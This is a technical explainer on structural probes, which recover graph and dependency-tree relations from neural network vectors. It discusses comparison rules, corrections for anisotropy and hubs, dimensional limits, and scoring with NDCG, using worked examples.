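# Structural probes: reading graphs and trees out of neural networks, and scoring the result

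## What a structural probe tests

A structural probe reads relations between items from a neural network's internal vectors and checks them against a known graph or tree. The items may be the words of a sentence, the nodes of a graph or the patches of an image. For example, in the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food," a probe can test whether a language model's vector for "chef" is closer to its vector for "was" than the vector for "store" is.

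The chef is the one who had no food, so the grammar links "was" to "chef", even though "store" comes directly before "was" and "chef" comes six words earlier. The sentence even contains the string "the store was out of food". Getting this right helps a model predict text, as the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates with two possible continuations. In one, the chef stocks up on ingredients and returns to the restaurant; in the other, the chef finds no food and tries the next store. A reader who has understood the grammar will expect the restaurant. If the vector for "was" is closer to the vector for "chef" than to the one for "store", the model's vectors reflect grammar over adjacency, at least for these three words. A probe repeats the comparison over many pairs of words in many sentences.

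### Vectors, layers and weights

A neural network computes with numbers, so it turns each item it receives into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that was often used in early work on syntax probes, each vector has 1,024 entries. Each vector marks a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, so any two vectors have a distance and an angle between them.

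The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind current language models and many vision models, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form. Leaving out some rescaling, a vector h that enters a layer leaves it as

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

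The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the input. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) transforms each position on its own. A word therefore has a different vector after every layer. Because a relation may show up at one layer and be faint at another, researchers usually run a separate probe at each layer.

Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on by multiplying the vectors by learned matrices, taking dot products, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The position then receives a mix of the other positions' vectors in those proportions. *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* describes how a head could in principle specialise in grammar, for instance by giving high weight to every pair of subject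 and verb. That would be one way for information about "chef" to reach the vector for "was".

The vectors that a network computes while it processes an input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, which stay the same for every input. The embedding table, which is part of the weights, holds one learned vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) or position. The table's vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, but the activation for "bank" a few layers up can differ between the two. A probe of the table could therefore find relations that are true everywhere, such as Tuesday coming after Monday, but not the grammar of a particular sentence, because each entry depends only on its token or position. The literature tends to call both kinds of vector "embeddings", which blurs the distinction. *A Survey on the Linear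 Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes activations as hidden embedding vectors.

Language models often split a word into several tokens, so researchers have to combine the tokens' vectors to get one vector per word. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages them. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of squares called patches, gives each patch a vector, and passes these vectors through its layers much as a language model does with tokens. The same kind of probe can then test whether two patches belong to one object.

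### Graphs and dependency trees

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and the path distance between any two nodes is the smallest number of edges needed to get from one to the other. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two nodes.

Linguists use trees to describe sentences. In a dependency tree, each word is a node, and each edge joins a word to the word it depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. In the example sentence, "chef" attaches directly to "was", at a path distance of 1. The path from "store" to "was" has 4 edges, passing through "to", "ran" and "chef". Sentences like this one, where path distance and word order disagree, are informative because when the two agree, a model that encoded only word position would appear to encode grammar.

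The sentence has 11 words, so its tree has 10 edges and there are 55 pairs of words. The 10 pairs with a path distance of 1 are the edges, so anyone who knows all the distances can redraw the tree, though not the direction of each dependency. Hewitt and Manning (2019) built their method on this fact in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Vectors also have distances between them, so one can test whether the distances between word vectors match those in the tree.

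### A property of one item, or a relation between two

Most probes test for a property of a single item. The researcher collects activations, pairs each with its correct label, and trains a small classifier of the form g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the trained parameters, and g turns the result into a label. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A probe for parts of speech receives the activation for "keys" and should return "noun".

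A probe for a relation takes two vectors. Given the vectors for "keys" and "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are", it should identify "keys" as the subject of "are". In the usual version, which Kulmizev and Nivre also describe, the researcher concatenates the two vectors and trains a classifier on the result. "Cabinet" is also a noun, and it is closer to the verb. A probe for nouns could label both words correctly even if the model's vectors don't encode which one is the subject of "are".

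Structural probes apply one comparison rule to every pair in an input, rather than classifying only chosen pairs, and check the results against the whole graph. For the chef sentence, this gives 55 values, which constrain one another if the graph is a tree. For example, if "ran" is one edge from "chef" and "chef" is one edge from "was", then "ran" cannot be five edges from "was". A classifier that classifies each pair separately can return answers that don't fit any tree.

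### The three choices in every structural probe

A researcher building a structural probe must choose a ground-truth graph, a rule for comparing two vectors, and a score. Results from two studies are hard to compare unless all three choices match.

For syntax, the choice of ground-truth graph is open to dispute. Hewitt and Manning took their trees from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of text, in the Stanford Dependencies format. Universal Dependencies, a widely used alternative, gives priority to content words as points of attachment. Under that scheme, "chef" and "was" would both attach to a word in "out of food", and the distance between them would be 2 instead of 1. Kulmizev and Nivre report an earlier study that used Hewitt and Manning's probe to compare Universal Dependencies with a variant that attaches words to function words such as prepositions. The choice made little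 difference for some languages' treebanks, but for others the results strongly favored one scheme. A poor score may therefore mean that the model lacks the relation, or that the researcher has drawn the wrong graph.

A probe can score poorly because it tests for information in different terms from those the model uses. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers tested instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

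Syntax is only one source of graphs. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) takes its graph from the relations a text describes between entities. In all these cases the nodes are things the model processes. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) use "graph probing" in another sense. Their nodes are the network's own neurons (the single entries of its activation vectors), and each edge records how strongly two neurons' values correlate across an input. Both papers train a predictor on that graph to estimate the model's performance, such as how well it predicts a text or whether its answer about an image is a hallucination. They don't use a known graph of words or patches.

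The second choice is the rule for comparing two vectors, x and y. A raw comparison takes their dot product, cosine or distance without any training. A distance probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance ‖B(x − y)‖² approximates path distance. A bilinear probe learns a matrix W and scores the pair by xᵀWy. Learning a matrix can help because a word's vector encodes its meaning, position and much else besides grammar, so distance over the whole vector may mostly reflect those other things. But a trained probe may also supply some structure that the vectors lack. A bilinear probe can represent the direction of a dependency, since xᵀWy and yᵀWx can differ, but distance is the same in both directions and so cannot show that "chef" depends on "was" rather than the reverse.

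Plain accuracy over pairs is a poor score for a probe. In the chef sentence, 45 of the 55 pairs are not neighbours, so a probe that always predicted "no edge" would be right in 82 per cent of cases. Researchers therefore use measures that reward finding the edges. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true tree edges that appear in the probe's predicted tree. For normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the probe ranks the other nodes from most to least related to each node, and true neighbours add more to the score the nearer they are to the top. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the true ones. These measures can rank the same sets of vectors differently. In Hewitt and Manning's results, layer 15 of BERT-large recovers more edges than layer 16 (82.5 against 81.7 per cent) but has a lower rank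 correlation (0.86 against 0.87).

An average can also hide differences between grammatical relations, so *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) breaks down the share of recovered edges by relation. Its training and development data contain forty-two relations.

### Three claims that a score may support

A researcher who gets a high score might conclude that a probe can decode the relation from the vectors, that the relation has a geometric layout in them, or that the model uses the relation to produce its output. These are different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

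Decoding is the weakest claim, because it requires only that some procedure recovers the relation better than chance. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* says that such a study shows only whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". Failure is therefore hard to interpret, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it, as Barez and colleagues note. Success is also hard to interpret when the probe is powerful. A large network trained on thousands of parsed sentences could learn a fair amount of English grammar itself, and could then succeed using little from the vectors beyond the identity and order of the words.

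The geometric claim is stricter than decodability. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. They wanted to test whether a single linear map, the same for every sentence, brings the squared distances between all pairs of words into line with path distance in the tree. A relation can be decodable without passing that test. If one entry in each word's vector held the position number of that word's parent in the tree, a short program could read off the entire tree, but distances between the vectors would track path distance poorly. Other studies propose richer layouts. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, the distance between two entities marks whether a relation exists, and the direction between them marks its type.

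Decoding a structure from a network's vectors, or finding it in their geometry, doesn't show that the network uses it. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the output of a vision transformer they had trained to count objects. They copied the activation of a patch from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but a copied patch could change the predicted count from 1 to 2. These weren't strictly structural probes, because the count is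 a property of the whole image and not a relation between patches, but there is no obvious reason why relations would be exempt from the same problem.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence on all three claims for one relation, which is unusual. They gave language models small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between nodes. A learned linear map predicted tree distances in held-out examples better than it did when the researchers shuffled the nodes, which supports decoding. The map reduced the activations to at most five dimensions, in which ordinary distance stood for tree distance, so the result also supports a geometric layout.

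To test whether a 14-billion-parameter model uses the directions that their probes had found, they deleted those directions from its activations and had it solve the problems again. Accuracy fell on problems that the model had previously got right, but it fell about as far when they deleted the same number of directions chosen only because the model's activations varied most along them. The model evidently needs something in the probes' directions, but the comparison does not show whether that something is tree distance. A test on grade-school mathematics problems, where the tree links the steps of the model's reasoning, used random directions as the control. Deleting the distance probe's directions lowered the same model's accuracy by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for an equal number of random directions.

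## Comparing raw vectors by dot product, cosine or distance

Comparing raw vectors is the simplest structural probe. It involves no training, so any relation it detects must already be in the vectors. The network may not have learned that relation, though, since even a transformer with random weights can give adjacent items similar vectors.

### The procedure

The first step is to get one vector per item. If the relation holds in every context, as the order of the months does, the researcher can use each item's row in the embedding table or average the item's activations over many texts. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. If the relation is specific to one input, as a dependency tree is to its sentence, averaging would erase it, so the researcher uses each word's activation in that sentence.

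The choice of vector can greatly affect the cosine between sentences. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Averaging the model's outputs for the individual tokens instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453.

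The second step is to compare all pairs. If the n vectors are the rows of a matrix X, then XXᵀ contains every dot product, and the cosines and distances can be computed from those. The last step is to take each item in turn as the query and rank the other n − 1 items from most to least similar.

### When the three comparisons agree

Let x be the query's vector and y a candidate's. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

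‖x − y‖² = (x − y)·(x − y) = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

and the cosine is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). Within one list the query's length ‖x‖ is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the order. If the candidates also have equal lengths, only x·y varies, and a larger dot product means both a larger cosine and a smaller distance. All three comparisons then produce the same ranking. Rescaling every vector to length 1 guarantees this, and the squared distance becomes 2 − 2cos(x, y).

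When candidates differ in length, the three measures can rank them differently. Cosine does not depend on length. For a candidate at an angle θ below 90 degrees from the query x, the dot product increases with the candidate's length, while the distance is smallest when that length is ‖x‖cos θ.

Take the query Q = (1, 0), whose true neighbours are P and R:

| Candidate | Neighbour of Q? | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
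|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.9, 0.1) | yes | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| R = (0.8, −0.3) | yes | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| S = (3, 3) | no | 4.24 | 3 | 0.71 | 3.61 |
| T = (0, 1) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| U = (−1, 0) | no | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The dot product ranks the candidates S, P, R, T, U. Cosine ranks them P, R, S, T, U, and distance ranks them P, R, T, U, S. Only S changes position relative to the others. It is 45 degrees away from Q but more than four times as long, and its length puts it first by dot product and last by distance. Cosine and distance both place the true neighbours in the top two positions, so they get a perfect NDCG score and the dot product gets a lower one. The result could be different with other vectors, or if S were a true neighbour, in which case distance would do worst.

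### Vectors crowded in one direction

The vectors in the example are spread around the origin, but in many networks they aren't. Suppose a network adds (10, 0) to all six vectors. Every distance stays the same, because the addition cancels in x − y. But all five candidates now have a cosine above 0.97 with Q, and their new ranking by cosine is U, P, R, T, S. U, which used to point directly away from Q, now has a cosine of exactly 1.

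*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found this kind of crowding in three early language models. If vectors pointed in all directions equally, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This is called anisotropy and is usually pictured as vectors packed into a narrow cone. A cosine of 0.95 between two words means little if random pairs average 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from each result. This makes a single value easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking of pairs, because the same constant is subtracted from each one.

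Crowding is still common in recent models but not universal. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average random-pair cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, and 0.90 in XGLM-4.5B. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that even the least crowded layers averaged 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), however, the final activations of different prompts had an average cosine of only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models, compared with 0.8 in Pythia. These studies sampled different kinds of vectors, so researchers should measure the random-pair average for their own.

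Crowding can also make vectors appear to form a graph. In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) linked any two tokens in a passage whose raw cosine exceeded a threshold, then looked for a path between two words with unrelated meanings. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a path existed in 7.5 per cent of passages at a threshold of 0.81 and in 48.5 per cent at 0.75, averaging about four or five steps. Layer 2 had almost no paths. Sayeedi concludes that deep layers organise concepts into a "small-world" network. But if deeper layers are simply more crowded, more pairs will pass any fixed threshold, and short paths will appear whether or not the links are meaningful. Centring the vectors first, or comparing the result with random pairs from other passages, would help distinguish these explanations.

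Centring means subtracting the average vector from every vector. In the shifted example, it returns P and R to the top of the ranking, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.95, while U drops to 0.01. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* centres its vectors before every cosine analysis. Centring can change rankings by dot product or cosine, but it doesn't change distances.

### A few dominant dimensions

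The cosine of two vectors x and y is a sum over their dimensions, in which dimension i contributes xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖). Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, a single dimension contributed at least 99 per cent of the average cosine. In the last layer, XLNet's largest dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to 0. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than about 11 per cent of the average cosine.

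A large but constant dimension would mostly just raise all the cosines. To test whether the dominant dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest one and recomputed the cosines. The new cosines explained under 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and under 3 per cent in the last layer of XLNet. Ranking pairs by raw cosine in these layers is therefore close to ranking them by one dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

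The similarity or distance score may have little to do with the relation under test. The dimensions that dominated it responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, although the effect was larger in BERT.

Centring can't fix a dimension that varies too much. Standardizing can, because it also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

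zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i over a large sample. Another option, "all-but-the-top", subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. A third replaces each entry with its rank among the entries of the same vector, so that an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections by comparing cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Standardizing worked best overall, improving on the raw vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Later layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning when raw vectors were compared, but they did about as well as the middle layers after standardizing. A layer can therefore score poorly on raw vectors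 because of how they are compared, even if it still holds the information.

Holmström and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where their measure of sharing between languages peaked, two directions held 98 per cent of the variance, and therefore 98 per cent of the average squared distance between random pairs. Much of the information about which language a text was in was in the other directions. Random pairs had an average cosine of 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, but OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 directions to reach 98 per cent of the variance, so the average cosine alone doesn't show whether a few directions dominate.

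No correction is best for every graph. Standardizing gives each dimension equal weight, including any that hold only noise, and the evidence for it comes mostly from word similarity. Trying several corrections and reporting the best score is also a small amount of fitting, so it is safer to choose the correction in advance and report the raw score next to it.

### Hubs and frequent words

In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs are especially harmful to a structural probe because in most graphs each node has only a few neighbours. For example, the months form a ring in which each month has two neighbours, so if one month were ranked nearest to all eleven others, nine of those rankings would be wrong.

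Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, explain how hubs can arise from geometry alone. If random points are drawn from a bell curve in 300 dimensions, nearly all the distances between them will be around 25, with none below 20. When distances are this similar, a point slightly nearer the centre of the data becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them.

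One study looked for hubs, defined as items among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, in five language models, using 50,000 short snippets from each of three text collections. When snippets were compared by Euclidean distance, the hubs were near neighbours of snippets with unrelated meanings. When the comparison was between the vectors that the models use to score each possible next token, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT.

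The models' own predictions also had hubs, but these were harmless. To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its activation with every token's vector and converts the results to probabilities. The tokens that kept appearing near the top were common ones such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one set of snippets, Pythia was right 39 per cent of the time when its first choice was a hub and 28 per cent when it wasn't. Comparing two raw activations is a different operation, and the model's training doesn't directly require it to give sensible results.

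Corrections for hubs penalise items that are close to many others. One such correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine with 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y), where r is an item's average cosine with its nearest neighbours. A hub has a high r, so it ranks lower in other items' lists of neighbours.

Word frequency causes a more systematic error. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, relative to human judgements, even after controlling for how many meanings a word has. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests that the cause is the greater length of these words' vectors, and corrects for this by discounting the length. The dot product may instead overstate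 the similarity of frequent words, since longer vectors tend to score higher. The most frequent words in a dependency tree are ones like "the" and "to", so either error could mainly affect certain grammatical relations.

### How much a few dimensions can hold

Even without these distortions, vectors with too few dimensions can't represent every graph. In a star graph, for example, one central node is joined to several leaves, which have no other neighbours. A perfect ranking requires every leaf to be closer to the centre than to any other leaf. In two dimensions, this is possible for at most five leaves.

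To see why, place six leaves around a centre p. The lines from p to the leaves divide 360 degrees into six angles, so at least one angle is 60 degrees or less. Call the two leaves on either side of it a and b, with a at least as far from p as b is. By the law of cosines,

‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖a − p‖² + ‖b − p‖² − ‖a − p‖‖b − p‖ ≤ ‖a − p‖²

The first step holds because the cosine of the angle is at least ½, and the second because b is no farther from p than a is. So b is at least as close to a as p is, and p is not the strict nearest neighbour of a. Five leaves can fit if they are at the corners of a regular pentagon with p at its centre. In three dimensions, at most twelve leaves can fit.

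Cosine is more restrictive in the plane. It depends only on direction, so the points effectively lie on a circle, and each can be the strict nearest neighbour of at most one other point on each side. The dot product has no such limit. If the leaves all lie within the same half of the plane, a long enough vector through the middle of that half has the largest dot product with each of them. In the worked example, S is the top match for Q, P, R and T. This makes stars easy to represent, but it also lets a long vector rank first for points it isn't connected to.

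Dot products can need many dimensions to represent graphs in which nodes have few neighbours but those neighbours are often joined to each other, as in many social networks. In *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) modelled a graph by giving each of its n nodes one vector. The probability of an edge is the dot product of the two nodes' vectors, cut off at 0 and 1. They proved that if the nodes with at most c expected neighbours form at least Δn triangles, with c and Δ fixed, the number of dimensions must grow almost in proportion to n.

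The argument is simplest when all vectors have the same length L. Each edge then has probability at most L², so the expected number of triangles is at most L²c²n. Reaching Δn triangles therefore requires L to be at least √Δ/c. But each node has few neighbours, so most pairs of vectors must have dot products that are near zero or negative, and many such vectors can fit only in a space with many dimensions. A standard inequality for the rank of a matrix gives a lower bound of (n/c) · L⁴/(L⁴ + 1) on the number of dimensions.

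This result depends on the model's details. In *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020) gave each node two vectors, x for use as the query and y for use as the candidate, and scored a pair by xᵢ·yⱼ. With that change, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to store any graph exactly if no node has more than c neighbours. Real networks often needed fewer. Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, fitted into 16 dimensions, and Pubmed, with 19,581 papers, into 48. Chanpuriya and colleagues caution that a perfect reconstruction may show little beyond the fact that no node has many neighbours.

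Seshadhri and colleagues' bound also does not apply to distance. A graph made of separate groups, with every node joined to all the others in its group, can have as many triangles as its node degrees allow. Yet its nodes can be placed on a line, with each group's members close together and the groups far apart. Ranking by cosine works too, in two dimensions, if each group has its own direction. The bound applies to dot products that must separate edges from non-edges at fixed cut-offs, whereas a ranking only has to put each node's neighbours ahead of its other candidates.

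The catch is precision. If there are many groups, neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a little noise will scramble the lists. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, therefore require a gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant items. They consider a search engine that represents queries and documents as vectors of length 1, and ask how many dimensions it needs if every possible set of k documents, out of n, must be the top result for some query. If the scores inside and outside the set must differ by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

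d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof shows that two queries with different results must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries then don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2 and 3,296 for k = 1,000.

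A single graph is much less demanding, because each node has only one set of neighbours. For 1,000 queries with different results, the same argument gives a minimum of 3 dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) also proved that, for the full problem, on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to achieve the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. If no gap is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, but the known construction is fragile, guaranteeing a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 1,000 documents and k = 2.

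In practice, models fail at retrieval tasks even when they have far more dimensions than the task needs. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents listing what different people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. When they optimised the vectors directly on the answers, 12 dimensions were enough. But the best embedding model they tested, with 4,096 dimensions, placed only 54 per cent of the correct documents in its top two. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports a similar gap on realistic search benchmarks, and proves that finding a good query encoder can be computationally hard even when suitable vectors exist. A poor raw score from a layer with thousands of dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the graph couldn't fit in them. Dimension limits matter more for two-dimensional plots of activations, which can't show even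 a six-leaf star with every leaf closer to the centre than to any other leaf.

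## Scoring a ranking of neighbours with NDCG

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores each node's ranked list of candidates, with a score of 1 when all the true neighbours come first. It comes from research on search engines, where a query takes the place of the node and the candidates are documents. NDCG values are easy to misread because a random order may average 0.01 in one graph and 0.92 in another.

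### From gain to NDCG

Every candidate has a relevance, which the researcher takes from the ground-truth graph. In the binary version, neighbours of the query node have relevance 1 and all other nodes have relevance 0. The gain is the credit for a candidate before its rank comes into play, and in the simplest case it equals the relevance. The discount then shrinks the gain of candidates further down the list. Adding up the results over the first k ranks gives the discounted cumulative gain:

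DCG@k = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

Here gainᵢ is the gain of the candidate at rank i, and k is the cutoff. Without a cutoff, the sum runs over the whole list. A neighbour at rank 1 contributes 1, and at ranks 2 to 5 it contributes 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39.

A node with many neighbours can reach a higher DCG than a node with few, which is why *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) recommends normalizing. The ideal DCG is the DCG of the best possible order, with candidates sorted from most to least relevant, and

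NDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k

In the earlier example, the query Q has two neighbours, P and R, among five candidates. The dot product ranks the candidates S, P, R, T, U, which puts the neighbours at ranks 2 and 3. This ranking has a DCG of 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131. The ideal ranking puts the neighbours at ranks 1 and 2 and has a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The dot product's NDCG is therefore 1.131 / 1.631 = 0.69. Cosine and distance both rank P and R first, so their NDCG is 1.0.

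NDCG goes back to *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), in which Järvelin and Kekäläinen wanted to give search engines more credit for highly relevant documents than for marginal ones. They graded documents from 0 to 3 and discounted lower ranks because users are less likely to read that far. They chose a logarithmic discount because dividing by the rank itself seemed too steep. In a structural probe, no user reads down the list of nodes, and a neighbour at rank 5 is as much a neighbour as one at rank 1. The discount still makes some sense if the aim is to redraw the graph from the top of each list, but its exact shape is a convention borrowed from search.

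Their formula also differs slightly from the one above. It divides the gain at rank i by log_b(i) and applies no discount at ranks below the base b. With b = 2, the first two ranks count in full. With b = 10, the first ten do, so every order of five candidates would score 1. In the version with log(i + 1), the base doesn't matter, because it cancels when DCG is divided by the ideal DCG.

Researchers now use NDCG to score vectors as well as search results. In *Artist Similarity with Graph Neural Networks*, Korzeniowski, Oramas and Gouyon (2021) trained a network to give musicians similar vectors if a music guide listed them as related. They ranked each artist's nearest neighbours by distance and computed NDCG at a cutoff of 200 with binary relevance. In *Bundle Optimization for Multi-aspect Embedding*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a known layout of 214 points as the reference instead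 of a graph. For each point, they listed the nearest tenth of the points in the true layout and in the one their method recovered, compared the two lists using NDCG, and averaged the scores over all points.

### Graded relevance

Binary relevance treats a node two edges away like one ten edges away. If near misses should earn some credit, relevance can fall with path distance instead. In the chef sentence, the path from "was" to "store" runs through "chef", "ran" and "to". Setting relevance to 4 minus the path distance gives "chef" 3, "ran" 2, "to" 1 and "store" 0. Suppose these are the only candidates for "was", and a probe ranks them "ran", "chef", "to", "store". Then

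DCG = 2 + 3 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.39

and the ideal order has a DCG of 4.76, so the NDCG is 0.92.

Many researchers replace the gain rel with 2^rel − 1. Relevances of 3, 2, 1 and 0 then become gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the same order scores 0.84, because putting "ran" ahead of "chef" now lowers the score more. With binary relevance the two conventions are identical, because 2¹ − 1 = 1 and 2⁰ − 1 = 0.

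The exponential gain can become extreme when there are many grades. Wei, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Global-Aware Edge Prioritization for Pose Graph Initialization*, rank pairs of photographs by how useful they are for reconstructing a scene in 3D. The photographs are nodes, and the pairs are candidate edges. In their formula, the edge that truly belongs at rank r out of M has relevance M − r and gain 2^(M−r) − 1, so each edge has about twice the gain of the next. In a long list, the best edge contributes about 65 per cent of the ideal DCG, and everything after the first ten or so has almost no effect on the score.

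Using minus the path distance as the relevance breaks NDCG. Every gain is then negative, so the ideal DCG is negative too, and a worse order gets a score above 1. *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020) points out that widely used software avoids such scores by setting negative relevance to zero, which here would make every label zero. The paper proposes rescaling between the lowest and highest possible scores, which in its tests kept NDCG's statistical power and made it more stable. For path distances, subtracting each distance from a fixed maximum is simpler, as in the "chef" example.

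Graded relevance also raises the score of a random order. For the four words above, random orders average 0.81 with the plain gain and 0.75 with the exponential gain, so the scores of 0.92 and 0.84 are only about 0.1 better than random.

### Is 0.69 better than chance?

The dot product's NDCG of 0.69 is lower than the average for a random order of the same five candidates, which is 0.72. In a random order, each candidate is equally likely to be at each rank, so the expected gain at every rank is 2/5. The discounts at the five ranks add up to 2.948, so the expected DCG is 0.4 × 2.948 = 1.179. Dividing this by the ideal DCG of 1.631 gives 0.72.

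Other scores for the same order disagree about whether it beats chance:

| Score | Dot-product order | Average of random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ROC AUC | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| NDCG, full list | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| NDCG at 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Precision at k is the share of the top k candidates that are neighbours. One of the top two, S and P, is a neighbour, so precision at 2 is 1/2. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the neighbours' ranks. The neighbours here rank second and third, so it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first neighbour. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of neighbour and non-neighbour pairs in which the neighbour ranks higher, which is four out of six here.

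The scores disagree because they weight first place differently. The neighbours have an average rank of 2.5, better than the 3 expected at random, and AUC depends only on that average. Precision at 2 treats the first two ranks alike, so it doesn't matter that S is ahead of P. Moving a neighbour from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers DCG by 0.37, while moving one from rank 4 to rank 5 lowers it by only 0.04. The dot product's NDCG therefore falls more from putting S first than it rises from keeping both neighbours out of the last two places. Average precision and reciprocal rank also weight first place heavily.

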